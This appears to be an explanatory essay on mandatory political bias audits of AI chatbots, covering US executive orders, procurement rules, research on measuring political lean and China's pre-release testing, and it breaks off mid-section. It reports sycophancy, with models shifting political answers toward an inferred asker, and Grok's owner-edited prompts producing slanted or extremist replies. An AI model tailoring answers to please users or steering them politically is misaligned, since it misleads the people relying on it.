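# Should audits of political bias in AI models be required?

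## What do US rules and proposals require?

A political bias audit is a structured check, against stated criteria, of whether an AI model's answers favor one political side. The models discussed here are large language models (LLMs), such as those behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text and answer written requests. In the United States, calls for these audits come mostly from conservatives, who believe the leading models lean against them. As of December 2026, no federal law requires developers to audit a model for political bias before the public uses it. Rules do apply to the models that federal agencies buy, and a draft Senate bill would go much further.

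People tend to use "audit" for three kinds of test, which differ in who runs them. In a self-audit, the developer tests its own model. In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the developer nor the government does the testing. In a government test, a public agency tests the model itself, as a buyer or as a regulator. A company publishing its own results raises quite different worries from an agency running secret tests on a supplier.

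Political slant can enter a model at several points, beginning with the text it learns from. Developers have the most direct control over two later points, post-training and the system prompt. Post-training follows the initial training on text and shapes how a model answers and what it refuses. Typically, people rate answers or write example answers, and training pushes the model toward what they prefer, so the raters' politics or the company's guidelines can influence its answers. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user writes anything. An operator can rewrite it in minutes and give different customers different versions, so a test of one customer's chatbot may reveal little about the chatbot that everybody else uses.

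### From discrimination to neutrality

Early US laws on AI bias dealt with discrimination in areas such as hiring, not with the politics of a chatbot's answers. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool favors candidates of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and compares the rates. Colorado's broader AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, meaning those that weigh heavily in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators revised the act in 2026.

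The Trump administration regards laws of this kind as a cause of bias. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump singled out Colorado's act, arguing that banning unequal outcomes between groups could push models to give false answers. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and directed the Federal Trade Commission to address state laws that alter truthful outputs, which led to a proposed policy statement. In New York's law, bias means an unequal result between groups, while in the federal orders it often means the adjustment a developer makes to even out that result.

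### What advocates want tests to catch

The fullest official case for neutrality is in the preamble to Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, which the Federal Register printed as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The preamble argues that Americans will increasingly learn and get their information through AI, so an ideology built into a model distorts what they learn. Trump's main target is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which he defines to cover both the distortion of facts about race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

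The preamble gives three examples. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first example fits Google's Gemini, which Google stopped from generating pictures of people in February 2024. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. This is roughly what advocates mean by steering, because the developer made a choice about values that users discovered only through absurd results.

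In most cases, users would not find out that a model is slanted. Newspaper readers usually have some idea of the paper's politics, but chatbot users don't see the system prompt, the guidelines for the raters, or the answer that a person with opposite views would have received. And when a handful of companies answer the questions of millions of people, one company's choice can tilt what much of the public reads about an election. Advocates add that many studies find models left of center. The worry about concealment is serious, but it is at least as good a reason for disclosure as for neutrality, because users can allow for a slant they can see.

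In the fall of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote to Google that its model Gemma had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her, and Google withdrew Gemma from its AI Studio website. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, her office's summary of her draft bill, now refers to a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures" across AI systems. Inventing such an allegation is a serious failure, but models make up claims about people of all parties. Showing a pattern of bias would require asking the same questions about comparable Democrats and counting the fabrications. Her complaint is a decent reason to run an audit, though it is weak evidence that the audit would find bias against conservatives.

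### What agencies may buy

The binding part of Executive Order 14319 covers federal purchases only. Trump wrote that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market, but that as a buyer it has an obligation to avoid models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Agency heads may buy only LLMs that their developers built in accordance with two standards, the Unbiased AI Principles:

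- Truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality. A model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI." Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in its outputs, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

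The word "intentionally" and the exception at the end narrow the second standard. A lean that a model picked up from its training text, without anyone wanting it, is hard to describe as an intentional judgment, and output tests can detect a lean but can't show whether anyone intended it. The exception also lets a developer encode a judgment openly. The order directs that vendors be able to meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and that agencies avoid demanding model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where practicable. However, the opening demand for a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool has no such limits, and DEI is the only dogma named in the text. An official could read the standard broadly.

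Trump's order does not assign anyone to do testing. If an agency gives a vendor a reasonable period to fix a breach of these terms and then terminates the contract over it, the vendor pays to decommission the model. The order creates no right that a private party can enforce against the government, so a citizen who thinks an agency's chatbot is partisan cannot sue under it.

Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, set out the details in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). He told agencies to request four things from every LLM vendor: an acceptable use policy; a summary "card" describing the model, system or data; user guides; and a way for users to complain about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general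 inbox is enough. Most large developers publish the three documents anyway.

Agencies may ask for more if their planned use calls for it. They can request information about post-training steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulation. They can also request the vendor's own bias evaluations and methods, such as "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics." This is the paired-prompt test, in which the tester sends the same request from two opposed political sides and compares the answers.

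Any testing under M-26-04 is self-auditing. Vought set no passing score and required no independent test. The only check he required on actual answers is a procedure for agency staff to report bad ones. This will catch an offensive reply much more reliably than a mild, steady lean, because no single answer with a mild lean looks wrong. Agencies should mark the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

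The memo also has sizable gaps in coverage. It exempts national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. For models taken under a free open-source license, agencies need only a due diligence procedure. Agencies often buy through resellers, who may not have the developer's information to hand over. The memo lapses on December 11, 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB extends it.

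### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, turned the principles into contract language. It also added a government test, which Vought had left out.

GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to meet both principles. It again used DEI as its example, but dropped the exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily see. GSA reserved the right to run automated assessments of the deployed system at any time, using its own benchmarks, for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors the government chose. Contractors had to provide the tools for these assessments. The government would own the benchmarks, data and methods and would not have to disclose them, though it could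 share the results.

Keeping a benchmark secret prevents vendors from training a model to pass it, but a contractor who cannot see the questions cannot tell whether the model is biased or the test is badly made. The draft also did not define "unsolicited ideological content." A lecture that nobody asked for is easy to classify, but a caveat attached to a disputed crime statistic is harder. One official might see the caveat as honesty about uncertainty, which the truth-seeking principle requires, while another might see it as ideology.

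If a system fell short, the government could suspend it until the contractor addressed the problem. If the government terminated the contract for cause over the principles, the contractor would owe reasonable decommissioning costs. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) that the draft included no repair period, no cap on the costs and no requirement that the government explain its finding. The lack of a repair period fell short of Trump's order, which calls for giving contractors a chance to fix problems.

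GSA opened a second draft for comment on June 17, under the title *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). This draft dropped the reference to DEI. A contractor would now owe decommissioning costs only after receiving specific written notice and failing to fix the problem, and the government would have to disclose enough for the contractor to understand the finding. The contracting officer would have to cap those costs in advance.

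GSA's June revision made the neutrality principles stricter, although most commentary treated it as a retreat. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the words "commercial efforts" had been removed, so contractors had to "ensure" compliance. The new text also listed possible sources of bias, including training data selection, fine-tuning (a form of post-training) and system prompts. The government kept the right to run unannounced tests, and it could keep the benchmarks secret until it cited bias as its ground for acting against a contractor. These terms were difficult for resellers, who would have to guarantee the neutrality of a model that another company had trained and could change. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, as Will (2026) reported in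 *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, and the neutrality principles were one point of contention.

The final text of GSA's AI contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its standing regulations immediately, with formal rulemaking to follow. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers purchases of LLMs, chatbots, agents and similar products in which the language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover a model that a contractor uses only on its internal systems.

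The final GSA policy keeps the government's right to test models. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes the final wording, under which the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM" for the same factors as in March, including "unsolicited ideological content". Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, adds that the government may use its own benchmarks on the system as configured for its users, and that contractors must make best efforts to supply the tools.

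GSA mainly removed the standard that the tests were meant to enforce, a ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. These requirements roughly match the truth-seeking principle but leave out the one on ideological neutrality. An agency can still test for ideological content, although the clause no longer plainly prohibits it. This change may not protect contractors much, because the government may now suspend use of a model "at any time," whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. An official who dislikes a test result can therefore suspend the model without proving a breach.

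After a termination for cause, decommissioning costs cannot exceed 25% of the affected order, so a contractor with a $2 million order risks at most $500,000 in those costs. Contractors must also report any material change that materially increases output bias within seven days of identifying it. Will does not report whether the June draft's notice-and-remedy step carried over. Trump's order still directs agencies to include time to fix violations in their contracts, so a vendor could argue for that time even if the step was dropped.

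Reactions to the final text were warmer than its history might suggest. Will (2026) took the title *'Hallelujah'* from Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, who said the cuts "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually." GSA cut the list of Unbiased AI Principles from the clause, but contractors must still hand over documentation and testing methods tied to those principles on request. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that models need testing for bias but objected to the undefined phrase next to "bias", which she feared could become code for content that officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought even "objectivity" left an agency some room to pressure a vendor, though less than before.

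The clause does little for the ordinary users advocates have in mind. The government tests the version configured for its own use, so a vendor could comply by giving that version a special system prompt and leaving the public product unchanged.

### Blackburn's draft bill

Title VIII of Senator Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would extend testing beyond government suppliers by requiring yearly third-party audits of high-risk AI systems. Her office says the purpose is to prevent "discrimination based on political affiliation." Its summary includes no test method, passing score, rule on who picks the auditor, or penalty specific to this title.

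The phrase "political affiliation" comes from older discrimination law, and it fits discrimination against people better than it fits complaints about slanted answers. A hiring tool that marks down applicants who list the College Republicans on their résumés discriminates by affiliation, and an auditor could measure this much as auditors in New York measure differences by sex. A chatbot that gives every user the same left-leaning account of tax policy treats Republicans and Democrats identically, so it discriminates only if the phrase covers ideas as well as people. An auditor would need to know which reading applies before choosing test questions.

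The definition of "high-risk" raises a similar problem. In Colorado's 2024 act, the term meant systems that play a substantial part in decisions about people's jobs, loans or housing. Under a similar definition, yearly audits would cover résumé screeners but largely miss the general-purpose chatbots that prompted the demand for audits. A definition broad enough to include chatbots would make the audits far more relevant to hidden steering, but it would also bring the government much closer to supervising what models say about politics.

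Title XVI of Blackburn's proposal would write the standards of Executive Order 14319 into statute, so that a later president could not revoke them alone. Title VI would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control, and would bar developers from deploying a system before complying. The proposal would assign tests for political bias to outside auditors instead.

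The act would generally take effect 180 days after enactment, but at the end of 2026 it is still a draft. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will need a sponsor to reintroduce it.

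## Can political bias be measured well enough to audit?

Blackburn's draft bill would require audits without naming a test, so auditors would have to choose one from published studies. Most of those studies find that chatbots lean left, but researchers disagree about whether the lean is a fixed feature of a model and what a neutral model would look like.

### The case that models lean left

The broadest early evidence comes from *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), in which David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, gave 24 chat models 11 political questionnaires, ten times each. The questionnaires turn answers into a position on one or more political scales. On the Political Compass Test, which scores economic and social views from −10 to +10, the models averaged −3.7 on economics (left of center) and −4.2 on social questions (on the libertarian side).

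Most of the other questionnaires gave similar results, but the Nolan Test put most models in the center. Since the same models took every test, an auditor's choice of questionnaire could determine whether a model passes. GPT-4 failed to give a usable answer about a third of the time, often replying that it had no political preferences. Rozado's software then asked again, up to ten times, so the scores partly reflect answers that models gave only after repeated prompting.

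Rozado accepted that people rarely ask a chatbot to tick boxes. For a report published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, scored 20 chat models in four ways:

- Word choice. He checked whether the models' writing was closer to the phrases that Democrats in Congress favor, such as "gun violence," or to Republican ones, such as "illegal immigrants."
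- Policy advice. Another model labeled the models' recommendations on 27 topics as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- Tone. The same labeling model rated how warmly each model wrote about 290 public figures.
- Questionnaires. He gave each model three of them, including the Political Compass.

On all four measures, the chat models leaned left on average. This is much better evidence than questionnaires alone, because three of the measures use ordinary writing. Rozado also tried the phrase method on a million news articles, and the results correlated closely (0.80) with an outside rating of the outlets' bias. He conceded that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, and that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking. The combined score also compares models only with each other, so it can't show where neutral lies.

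Models that had not yet gone through post-training showed a milder political lean, which suggests that post-training adds to the lean. But models without post-training often write incoherently, which would make any lean harder to detect.

Newer work also finds a leftward lean. *New results of state of the art LLMs* (Rozado, 2025) found that leading models still scored left of center on four questionnaires, with Grok 3 nearest the middle. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) summarized a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments while Gemini offered both sides.

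### Why the scores move

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, in 14 languages. They sampled 300 test configurations per model, varying features such as the instructions, framing, option order and answer format. On average across these configurations, most models landed on the libertarian left. But their scores shifted considerably with the wording of the instructions, the language, the answer format and whether the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. A single run therefore gives a poor estimate of a model's exact position, even if it gets the direction right.

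The test's scoring is also a problem. Debevc and colleagues worked out the hidden weights by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the test's website. Only 18 of the 62 statements affect the economic score, so each one has a large effect, and random answers produce economic scores with a standard deviation of about two points. Over many runs those scores average zero, which is also what a committed moderate would score.

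A score near zero may therefore mean that a model is moderate or that it barely responds to the questions. Four of the five least biased models in Rozado's 2025 ranking were small, with roughly seven billion parameters or fewer, and some of their apparent neutrality may come from responding weakly to the questions.

The language of a question can change which side a model takes. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 mostly international disputes. When the two sides spoke different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language was used in the question. Still, the answers are far from arbitrary, since the stance stayed the same through every prompt change in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue.

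The most awkward result for auditors is that a model's answers can depend on who appears to be asking. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six leading models on three instruments: the Political Compass, a shorter questionnaire from the Pew Research Center, and 1,540 Pew survey questions with known answers from Democrats and Republicans. All six models leaned left on all three instruments.

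They then added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of the 500 most partisan survey questions on which the models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. Five of the six models moved right of center on the Political Compass. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%, partly because models that were already closer to Democrats on about three quarters of the questions had little room to move further left.

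Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to guess who was asking when the prompt gave no clue. In 94% of replies the models named a researcher, pollster or academic, and they predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer 75% of the time. So some of the measured lean may be sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a questionnaire reveals a model's fixed politics. The lean doesn't disappear, however, since people who ask without describing themselves still get answers closer to the Democrats'. But an ordinary question might imply a different sort of asker than a multiple-choice one does, so the default score may not carry over to normal use. An audit would need to specify the asker in advance, and preferably test several. Even then, a model that matches its answers to each asker's politics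 could score as balanced on average.

### Asking users and counting votes

Another approach is to let the public judge ordinary answers. In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgments from comparisons of models' answers to 30 political prompts, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant, as Harrison (2025) reported in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Users often trusted a model more when it was prompted to be more neutral.

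The study's main strength is the agreement between parties, which oversensitive conservatives alone could not have produced. But users can't easily notice when an answer omits a fact, and they may mistake an accurate answer for a partisan one if their party disputes it. The ratings also conflict with other measures. Hall wrote in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that users judged Grok the most left-wing model, while Rozado had ranked an earlier Grok as the second least biased of 20.

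*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) compared models with real politicians by having the models vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. The researchers first removed the motions' persuasive preambles. Experts had already rated most of the parties on an economic and a cultural scale. The researchers used the parties' voting records to estimate how votes translate into positions on those scales, then placed the models on the same scales.

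Overall, the models scored center-left on economics and well away from conservative and far-right parties, but on cultural questions in the Netherlands they sat near the middle, far from the progressive parties. Positions on this scale are based on real votes, which gives them a meaning that scores from a website's hidden weights lack. But the researchers tested mostly small and older models and had only 9 to 15 parties per country for comparison. A model inclined to answer "for" will also score closer to whichever parties support the most motions.

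The range of views a model will argue for may matter more to users than its default position. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) told 27 models to adopt extreme political personas and write short essays on the Political Compass statements, to see how much of the compass each model would cover. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned left by default but covered 67% of it, whereas DeepSeek-R1 sat near the center and covered about 1%. A conservative who wants help with a speech would probably get more from Gemini. However, DeepSeek-R1 was among the most left-leaning models when Törnberg and Schimmel gave it the same questionnaire with tick-box answers, though the two teams may have run different versions.

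### Paired prompts and graded answers

The tests that developers published in late 2025 are closer to what OMB had in mind in its memo. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for a persuasive essay on Democratic health policy, and the other for the same on Republican policy. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model being tested refused.

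In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic ran Gemini and GPT-5 without a system prompt and the others with theirs, and it acknowledged that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

GPT-5 agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time, which somewhat eases the concern about Claude grading itself. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one was polite but empty, and Claude failed them.

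*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used four models with different reported political leanings to label partisan content. All four matched human labels about as well as GPT-4o did, and the study's main findings held with each, but their ratings differed in scale and political orientation. An auditor can probably rely on a model to sort more slanted text from less slanted text. A fixed pass mark is harder to defend, because the result would depend on which model did the grading.

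OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades answers one at a time. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. The GPT-5 thinking model then scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The model checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering personal opinions, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

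OpenAI reported worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for its o3 model and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and scores about 30% lower for GPT-5. The models showed the most bias on charged liberal questions. The company left out answers that rely on web search, where the choice of sources could also introduce bias.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. This figure is close to useless for an audit because it doesn't measure how often the political answers are slanted. It is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code.

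Developers have since replaced most of these models. Anthropic still covers political even-handedness in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models, including the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views in political discussions. That may not be an improvement for every request, since a user who wants a persuasive essay may not want it full of caveats.

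### How small a difference can a test detect?

In an invented example, Model A gives even-handed answers to 95% of 1,000 pairs, and Model B to 94% of a separate 1,000. The standard error of the difference is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000 + 0.94 × 0.06/1,000), or about 1.02 percentage points, which multiplied by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about two points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from three points in A's favor to one point in B's, so an auditor could not rank them. Reducing the margin to one point would take roughly 4,000 pairs per model.

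Giving both models the same pairs would usually narrow the margin of error somewhat. Writing many pairs on the same few topics would widen it, because a model that does badly on one abortion question is likely to do badly on the next. Neither adjustment matters for a gap as large as the 29 points between Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4. Current tests can flag a model that does badly, but if a rule rewarded the top scorer, chance would often decide which model that was.

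### Neutral by what standard?

Asking more questions won't help if auditors disagree about what a neutral answer is. Researchers and officials use at least four baselines for neutrality, and these give different results on questions such as whether human activity has caused most of the global warming since 1950. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that it has, but many Republican politicians dispute it.

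- Equal treatment. The model should help both sides equally well. This works for essay requests, but it doesn't tell the model what to answer when a user simply asks whether the claim is true.
- The midpoint between the parties. The model might answer that humans caused about half of the warming, which is false. The "neutral" answer would also move whenever a party changed its platform.
- Public opinion. The model should reflect what the public thinks, perhaps giving each view space in proportion to its support. A mistaken belief then becomes neutral once enough people hold it.
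- Factual accuracy. The model should answer yes. A tester who measures distance from the two parties would record this as a lean to the left.

Under the Unbiased AI Principles, a model should be both truth-seeking and neutral. If neutrality means the midpoint, no answer to this question can be both. Accuracy can also conflict with neutrality by looking right-leaning, as an accurate account of nuclear power's good safety record could, since Republicans support nuclear power more than Democrats do.

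Accuracy also can't be the test for many political questions. Whether the country should tax carbon depends on how people weigh costs today against harms later, and on questions like this equal treatment seems the best of the four. A sensible audit would separate factual questions from questions about values and hold them to different standards. Somebody would have to decide which questions are which, and I expect much of the political fight would move to that decision.

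### Effects on users, and a possible fix

Measured slant matters more if it changes what people think. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, cites evidence that messages written by models can shift political attitudes about as much as messages written by people. Those messages were meant to persuade, and a chatbot with a mild lean may have a much smaller effect.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers warned Republicans that models like ChatGPT lean left and warned Democrats that they lean right. Perceived bias made the model less persuasive, which supports the case for disclosure. But the two warnings contradicted each other, and the researchers varied people's beliefs about the model's slant, not the slant itself, so an unfounded accusation of bias may reduce persuasiveness about as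 much as a true one.

Developers can reduce some kinds of slant by training. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) began with asymmetries that are hard to see in a single answer. When they asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it wrote a long critique, but it declined a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique.

The researchers scored models on two measures because a model can do well on either one without being even-handed. Sentiment consistency is high when a model frames both sides alike, which it can do by hedging everything. Helpfulness consistency is high when it gives both sides substantial help, which it can do by adopting each user's slant. GPT-5.5 scored 38% on sentiment and 76% on helpfulness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41% and 73%. These scores are far below most of the even-handedness scores Anthropic published,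 largely because this rubric is stricter, so comparing percentages across tests is of little use.

Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on roughly 500 prompts for each measure. Its sentiment score rose from 21% to 62% and its helpfulness score from 52% to 95%. The final grading used a different model from the one that guided the training. The trained model scored higher than every leading model they tested.

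For sentiment, though, the method has the same weakness as the midpoint baseline, because it rewards answers halfway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample even where one side has the better evidence. But it took only about 1,000 prompts, so a developer could feasibly repeat it for a yearly audit.

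## Who would run the audits, and how have they done so far?

A developer can train a political slant out of a model, but someone has to check the result. The main examples of audits and similar checks so far are developers' tests of their own models, China's political review of chatbots before release, and the audits that the European Union requires large online platforms to pay for.

### Developers

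OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all promised neutrality or changed their models in ways that conservative critics had asked for. It is hard to say how much of this came from pressure, since the companies also have customers on the left and the right.

In February 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, to instruct them not to steer users toward an agenda and to engage with controversial subjects instead of avoiding them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of promoting "woke" AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by citing Rozado's ranking for the Manhattan Institute, in which Claude had done better than most rivals. A month later Anthropic released its paired-prompt test for anyone to use. Google had been more cautious in 2024, when it made Gemini decline questions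 about elections and point users to its search engine, which was even-handed but left the questions unanswered.

Meta conceded more to critics than other companies did. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that all leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and it blamed the text available on the internet. It reported that Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers about half as often as its predecessor, at a rate comparable to Grok's. Seven months later, Llama 4 finished last in Anthropic's comparison, far behind Grok. Both results may be honest, because the two companies measured different things, but readers have no way to choose between them. This is the basic problem with self-audits, because each company picks the test, the version and the date.

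Meta also settled a lawsuit in August 2025 by making the plaintiff, Robby Starbuck, an adviser on reducing political bias and false statements in its AI. Starbuck, an activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programs, had sued that April because Meta's chatbot falsely linked him to the January 6 riot at the Capitol. His complaint, like Senator Blackburn's about Gemma, was about an invented accusation. The settlement is a poor substitute for an audit because it gave an advisory role to an activist from one political side, and the announcement included no criteria for his work and no promise to publish results.

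### Grok's changing instructions

Elon Musk's xAI markets its chatbot Grok as truth-seeking and as an alternative to "woke" rivals. Grok's record in 2025 is the clearest evidence of how quickly an owner can change a model's political answers.

In February, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction. On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts.

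In early July xAI added an instruction to Grok's prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI apologized and said that a change to the code around the model, which was live for 16 hours, had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. When Grok 4 came out the same week, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel, and xAI rewrote the prompt again.

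The New York Times later asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of its prompt. Between May and July 11, the answers moved right on more than half of the questions, mainly those on government and the economy, and left on about a third, mostly social questions. The prompt edits therefore shifted Grok's answers without any retraining, though not always toward its owner's views.

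If an auditor had certified Grok in June, the certification would have applied to a version no longer in use by the second week of July. A yearly audit in November could have missed the episode, since Anthropic's test that month gave Grok 4 one of the highest scores for even-handedness. Rerunning the test whenever the instructions change would address this and takes little work once the questions exist, but the developer has to disclose the changes. The Times could compare versions largely because xAI had begun publishing its prompts after the May incident.

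### China's review before release

China already requires chatbots to pass a political test before the public can use them, and in that sense it does what US advocates of mandatory testing want. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values." A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the provider submits its assessment to the regulator's provincial office, which can test the model with its own questions, and the service cannot launch until the authorities accept the filing.

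A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the details of the assessment and took effect on November 1, 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks. It classes eight as violations of socialist values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

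Providers build three banks of questions and test the model on random samples from them:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

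Only the 90% mark is in the main text. The bank sizes, the samples and the refusal marks are in an appendix labeled "for reference." The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not compulsory. But the standard exists to support filing, so a provider that ignores the figures risks its approval. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, given how fast Chinese companies release models.

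A model could fail about half of the questions in the socialist-values group and still meet the 90% mark. The general bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the group's eight risks, or 400 out of 2,000. If a provider writes only that minimum, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 200 of them. The model may fail 100 questions in all, and every one of those failures could come from this group. The refusal test is much stricter on the same subjects.

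The bank of questions that a model should answer has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs," so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse all talk of politics. The model has to discuss the political system without producing anything on the risk list. Providers must also bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception," a standard that mixes accuracy with public opinion.

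This audit system has features that the American proposals lack. Providers update the questions at least monthly and need a procedure for retesting models after important updates, which addresses the gap that Grok exposed. They also may not train on a source if more than 5% of its sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy." Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so the companies had some say in how officials would test them. But the party in power defines what counts as a wrong answer, so a better procedure only makes its control more reliable.

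### American tests of Chinese models

The US government also tests models for political bias, but so far mostly models from other countries. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. According to Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*, the State and Commerce Departments had been asking Chinese models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English.

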